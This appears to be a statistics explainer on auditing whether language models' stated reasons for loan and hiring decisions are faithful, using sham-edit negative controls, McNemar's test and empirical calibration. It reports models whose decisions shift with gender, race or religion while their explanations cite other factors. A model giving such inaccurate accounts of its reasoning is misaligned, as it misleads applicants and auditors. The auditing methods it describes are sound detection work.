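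The main danger is that an edit has a side effect that consistently helps one version. In one pair, the applicant asks for money to "take a nice vacation" in the informal version, and for a "much-needed vacation" with his family in the formal one. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but it may have been responding to the mention of family or of needing a rest rather than to the tone. A sham edit that made similar additions without changing the tone would help separate these explanations.

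For gender and race, the audit contains a partial substitute for a negative control, because some features appear in both directions, such as "favours male" and "favours female". If the version promoting a feature were just better written, both features would show a positive effect. Instead, their effects have opposite signs, as expected if the models respond to gender.

In another, less reassuring check, the researchers regenerated the edits for nine hiring features three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. The four features that the audit had flagged in at least some runs had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five it hadn't flagged, such as willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0. These five aren't proper negative controls, because an employer might reasonably value them. But the audit has no set of edits known to do nothing, so we can't tell how often it would flag such an edit.

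As a closer control for Spanish, the researchers added fluency in French, German or Mandarin instead. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0. This suggests that the models weren't just responding to any second language. But each test used only 200 pairs, none of the effects was significant after correction, and QwQ-32B, the model with the original finding, wasn't among the four.

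### An invented loan audit

Consider an invented audit with a sham edit. A bank's model decides 2,000 loan applications and gives the debt-to-income ratio as its only reason each time. The auditor makes three edits to every application:

- The target edit doubles the debt-to-income ratio.
- The affiliation edit adds "I am an active member of my local mosque."
- The sham edit adds "I am an active member of my local gardening club."

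She compares each edited version with the original:

| Edit | Approval became rejection | Rejection became approval | Flip rate | Net effect towards rejection | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 600 | 20 | 31% | 29.0 points | 542.6 |
| Affiliation | 170 | 90 | 13% | 4.0 points | 24.6 |
| Sham | 124 | 116 | 12% | 0.4 points | 0.27 |

The ratio clearly matters, and in the direction the explanations imply. Flip rates alone would hide the effect of religion, and Yang and colleagues' test of how far answers move could hide it too, because the gardening club flips almost as many decisions as the mosque. But the mosque changes nearly twice as many approvals to denials as denials to approvals (p = 0.0000007), while the gardening club's flips are split almost evenly between the two directions (p = 0.61).

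The auditor should compare the two edits directly, by applying McNemar's test to the mosque and gardening club versions of each application. A significant result for one edit and a nonsignificant result for the other don't prove that the edits differ. In the table, the mosque version received 72 fewer approvals than the gardening club version, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points and the p-value about 0.001.

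The claim that only the ratio matters therefore looks false.

### Empirical calibration

One sentence about a gardening club is weak evidence of the side effects of editing. Another harmless sentence might have moved approvals by 2 or 3 points. Empirical calibration uses many negative controls to estimate how much such effects vary.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) introduced the method for studies of drug side effects in *Interpreting observational studies*. They reproduced published studies of a tuberculosis drug and an antidepressant, then applied the same designs to drugs that aren't believed to cause the illness being studied. Only about 5% of these negative controls should have had p-values below 0.05. In one design, 17 of 34 did, and in each of the other two, 33 of 46 did. The antidepressant seemed to double the odds of stomach bleeding (p < 0.001), but many of the negative controls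 had odds ratios as high or higher.

An ordinary p-value accounts for random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. It assumes that there is no systematic error, which doesn't shrink. Schuemie and colleagues assume instead that each study has some bias, and that these biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They estimate both from the negative controls and calculate:

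z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the new estimate. If μ and σ are both zero, the formula gives the usual z, which is the estimate divided by SE.

Applying this to edits of a prompt is an adaptation. Suppose the loan auditor makes 20 edits that should have no effect, such as adding membership of a film club or mentioning a pet. After she allows for sampling error, their systematic effects have a mean of 0.5 points towards rejection and a standard deviation of 1.5. The affiliation effect is 4.0 points with a standard error of 0.8, so:

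z = (4.0 − 0.5) / √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 3.5 / 1.70 = 2.06

The calibrated p-value is about 0.04, compared with 0.0000007 before calibration. If she had planned two tests, one for the ratio and one for affiliation, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.025 and the affiliation effect would no longer pass. The ratio effect would still pass, with a calibrated z of about 15.

More applications would hardly help. With an unlimited number, the standard error would fall to zero, but σ would still be 1.5, so z would be 3.5/1.5 = 2.33 and p about 0.02. An effect between −2.4 and 3.4 points could not reach significance at the 5% level with any number of applications. The average effect in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit, 3.4 points, is at the edge of this range, though nobody has measured whether their edits have side effects this large.

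The problem is worst in large samples, where even small biases become statistically significant. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a study of patient records, estimated that its systematic error typically shifted results by only about 6%. But 10 of its 22 negative controls were significant before calibration. After calibration, none were, and the link between stress and the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa lost its significance. An auditor who can run a model millions of times should expect the same problem.

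### Choosing edits for calibration

Schuemie's *Method Validity* recommends 50 to 100 negative controls, so 20 is few. The 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, but the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5. The calibrated p-value for affiliation could therefore be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.16.

The controls should also be independent of one another. Schuemie warns against using both "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot", and 20 rewordings of the gardening sentence would have the same fault. Each control should also have some potential for bias. Edits that only changed the last digit of a loan's reference number would make the estimate of σ too small.

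A supposedly harmless edit may have a real effect. For instance, membership of a gardening club might suggest that the applicant owns a house. Including such edits increases σ and can hide a real effect of religion. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem in medical studies, where some negative controls are only partly valid.

The central assumption is that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines calibration with repeated testing as data arrive. It calls this assumption "a leap of faith", but argues that assuming no systematic error is a bigger one.

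Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen challenged the assumption with simulations in which calibration failed because every negative control was strongly biased but the main result was not. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that real controls vary much more, and that no reasonable researcher would continue after seeing such strong bias in all of them. They recommend holding out each control in turn and calibrating it with the others. About 5% of the controls should then have p-values below 0.05. They acknowledge that this only checks the controls against one another, and doesn't test whether the main result has similar bias.

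Independent simulations suggest that how well calibration works depends heavily on the choice of controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested a related method that calibrates confidence intervals. In most scenarios, the calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often, though the estimate itself didn't reliably become more accurate. The improvement in the intervals was much larger when the controls shared the source of bias. For the loan audit, sentences about other clubs and societies are therefore better controls than spelling changes, because they share the form of the affiliation edit.

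Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect. Schuemie's team compared two painkillers without adjusting for differences between the patients, and found that no risk estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach significance after calibration. When they matched similar patients, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. An auditor could similarly make cleaner edits, which would reduce σ.

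### How many applications to test

For McNemar's test, the smallest net effect that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

(z for the threshold + 0.84) × √(flip rate / number of pairs)

With a threshold of 0.05, the first term is 1.96. At a flip rate of 13%, the smallest effect that an audit of 2,000 applications can detect is 2.3 points. With 200 applications, the minimum is 7.1 points, so the audit would probably miss the affiliation effect. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 10,000 applications. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raises the minimum for 2,000 applications from 2.3 to 3.3 points. These figures ignore systematic error, so the minimum for a calibrated test is higher.

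Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that an audit of 1,600 pairs could detect an effect of 4.6 points at this stricter threshold if a fifth of the pairs flipped. Most of the effects they found were smaller than that, so their audit probably missed many others of similar size. When they repeated the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, gender appeared in all five runs but minority ethnicity in only two.

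They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, partly because the strict thresholds exclude borderline results. But strict thresholds usually make the surviving estimates too large. If a true effect of 2 points needs an estimate of 3 to pass, it will appear in the results only when noise has exaggerated it. Retesting the flagged features on new applications would give less inflated estimates.

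### Showing that a feature has no effect

An equivalence test checks whether an effect lies within the auditor's margin, say 2 points either way. She runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of +2 or more and the other to rule out −2 or less. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely within the margin.

The sham edit's effect is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.77, so the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 1.7. It passes with a margin of 2 points but would fail with a margin of 1.

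Equivalence tests often need large samples. With 2,000 applications and a margin of 2 points, a sentence with no effect would pass only about 65% of the time. The auditor would need about 10,300 applications to give such a sentence an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 point.

Passing the test shows only that the average effect is small. With the gardening sentence, 240 decisions still changed, so the auditor would also have to show that rerunning the original applications changes about as many.

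Failed edits can also hide an effect. Suppose the editing software leaves the old ratio somewhere in a fifth of the applications, and the model reads the old ratio instead of the new one. The ratio would then seem less important than it is, and the gardening club control would not detect the problem. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that pull an estimate towards zero, and that positive controls may work better. The auditor could ask the model to state each applicant's ratio and check that the answer changes after the edit.

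### Fixing the plan in advance

The auditor should settle the wording of the affiliation sentence and the sham, as well as the margin, before she runs the model. Otherwise she could try several wordings and report the one with the most significant result. Bots and colleagues also advise stating the expected direction of the bias, to make clear which explanation a control is meant to test.

She can still explore, as long as she confirms what she finds on different data. For example, she could try several sentences on 200 applications, choose one, and test it on the other 1,800.

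Bots and colleagues provide a reporting checklist for epidemiologists. They ask researchers to explain why they used negative controls, how they chose them, what counts as a null result and whether they considered power. The following checklist adapts this advice to audits of stated reasons:

| What to report | In the loan audit |
|---|---|
| The stated reason and the claims it implies | The ratio affects decisions, and religion doesn't |
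| The model, its settings and the number of runs | Model version, temperature, one run per version |
| How the auditor scored the explanations | Which text she read, who or what judged it, and the judge's error rate |
| The exact edits and the tool that made them | The full wording of all three edits |
| Each control and the bias it should reveal | The gardening club, for the effect of adding a sentence about membership |
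| What counts as no effect | A 90% interval within 2 points of zero |
| The smallest effect the audit could detect | 2.3 points at the 5% level, before calibration |
| Every feature tested, including those dropped | Two, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 |
| The rule for stopping | None, because the auditor tested all 2,000 applications |
| Flips in each direction | 170 and 90 for affiliation |
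| Results before and after calibration | p = 0.0000007 and p = 0.04, from 20 control edits |
| Results of the positive control | How often the model stated the new ratio correctly |
| Changes to the plan | Any edit or test added after seeing the results |

The flips in each direction take little space to report, and they let readers repeat McNemar's test themselves.
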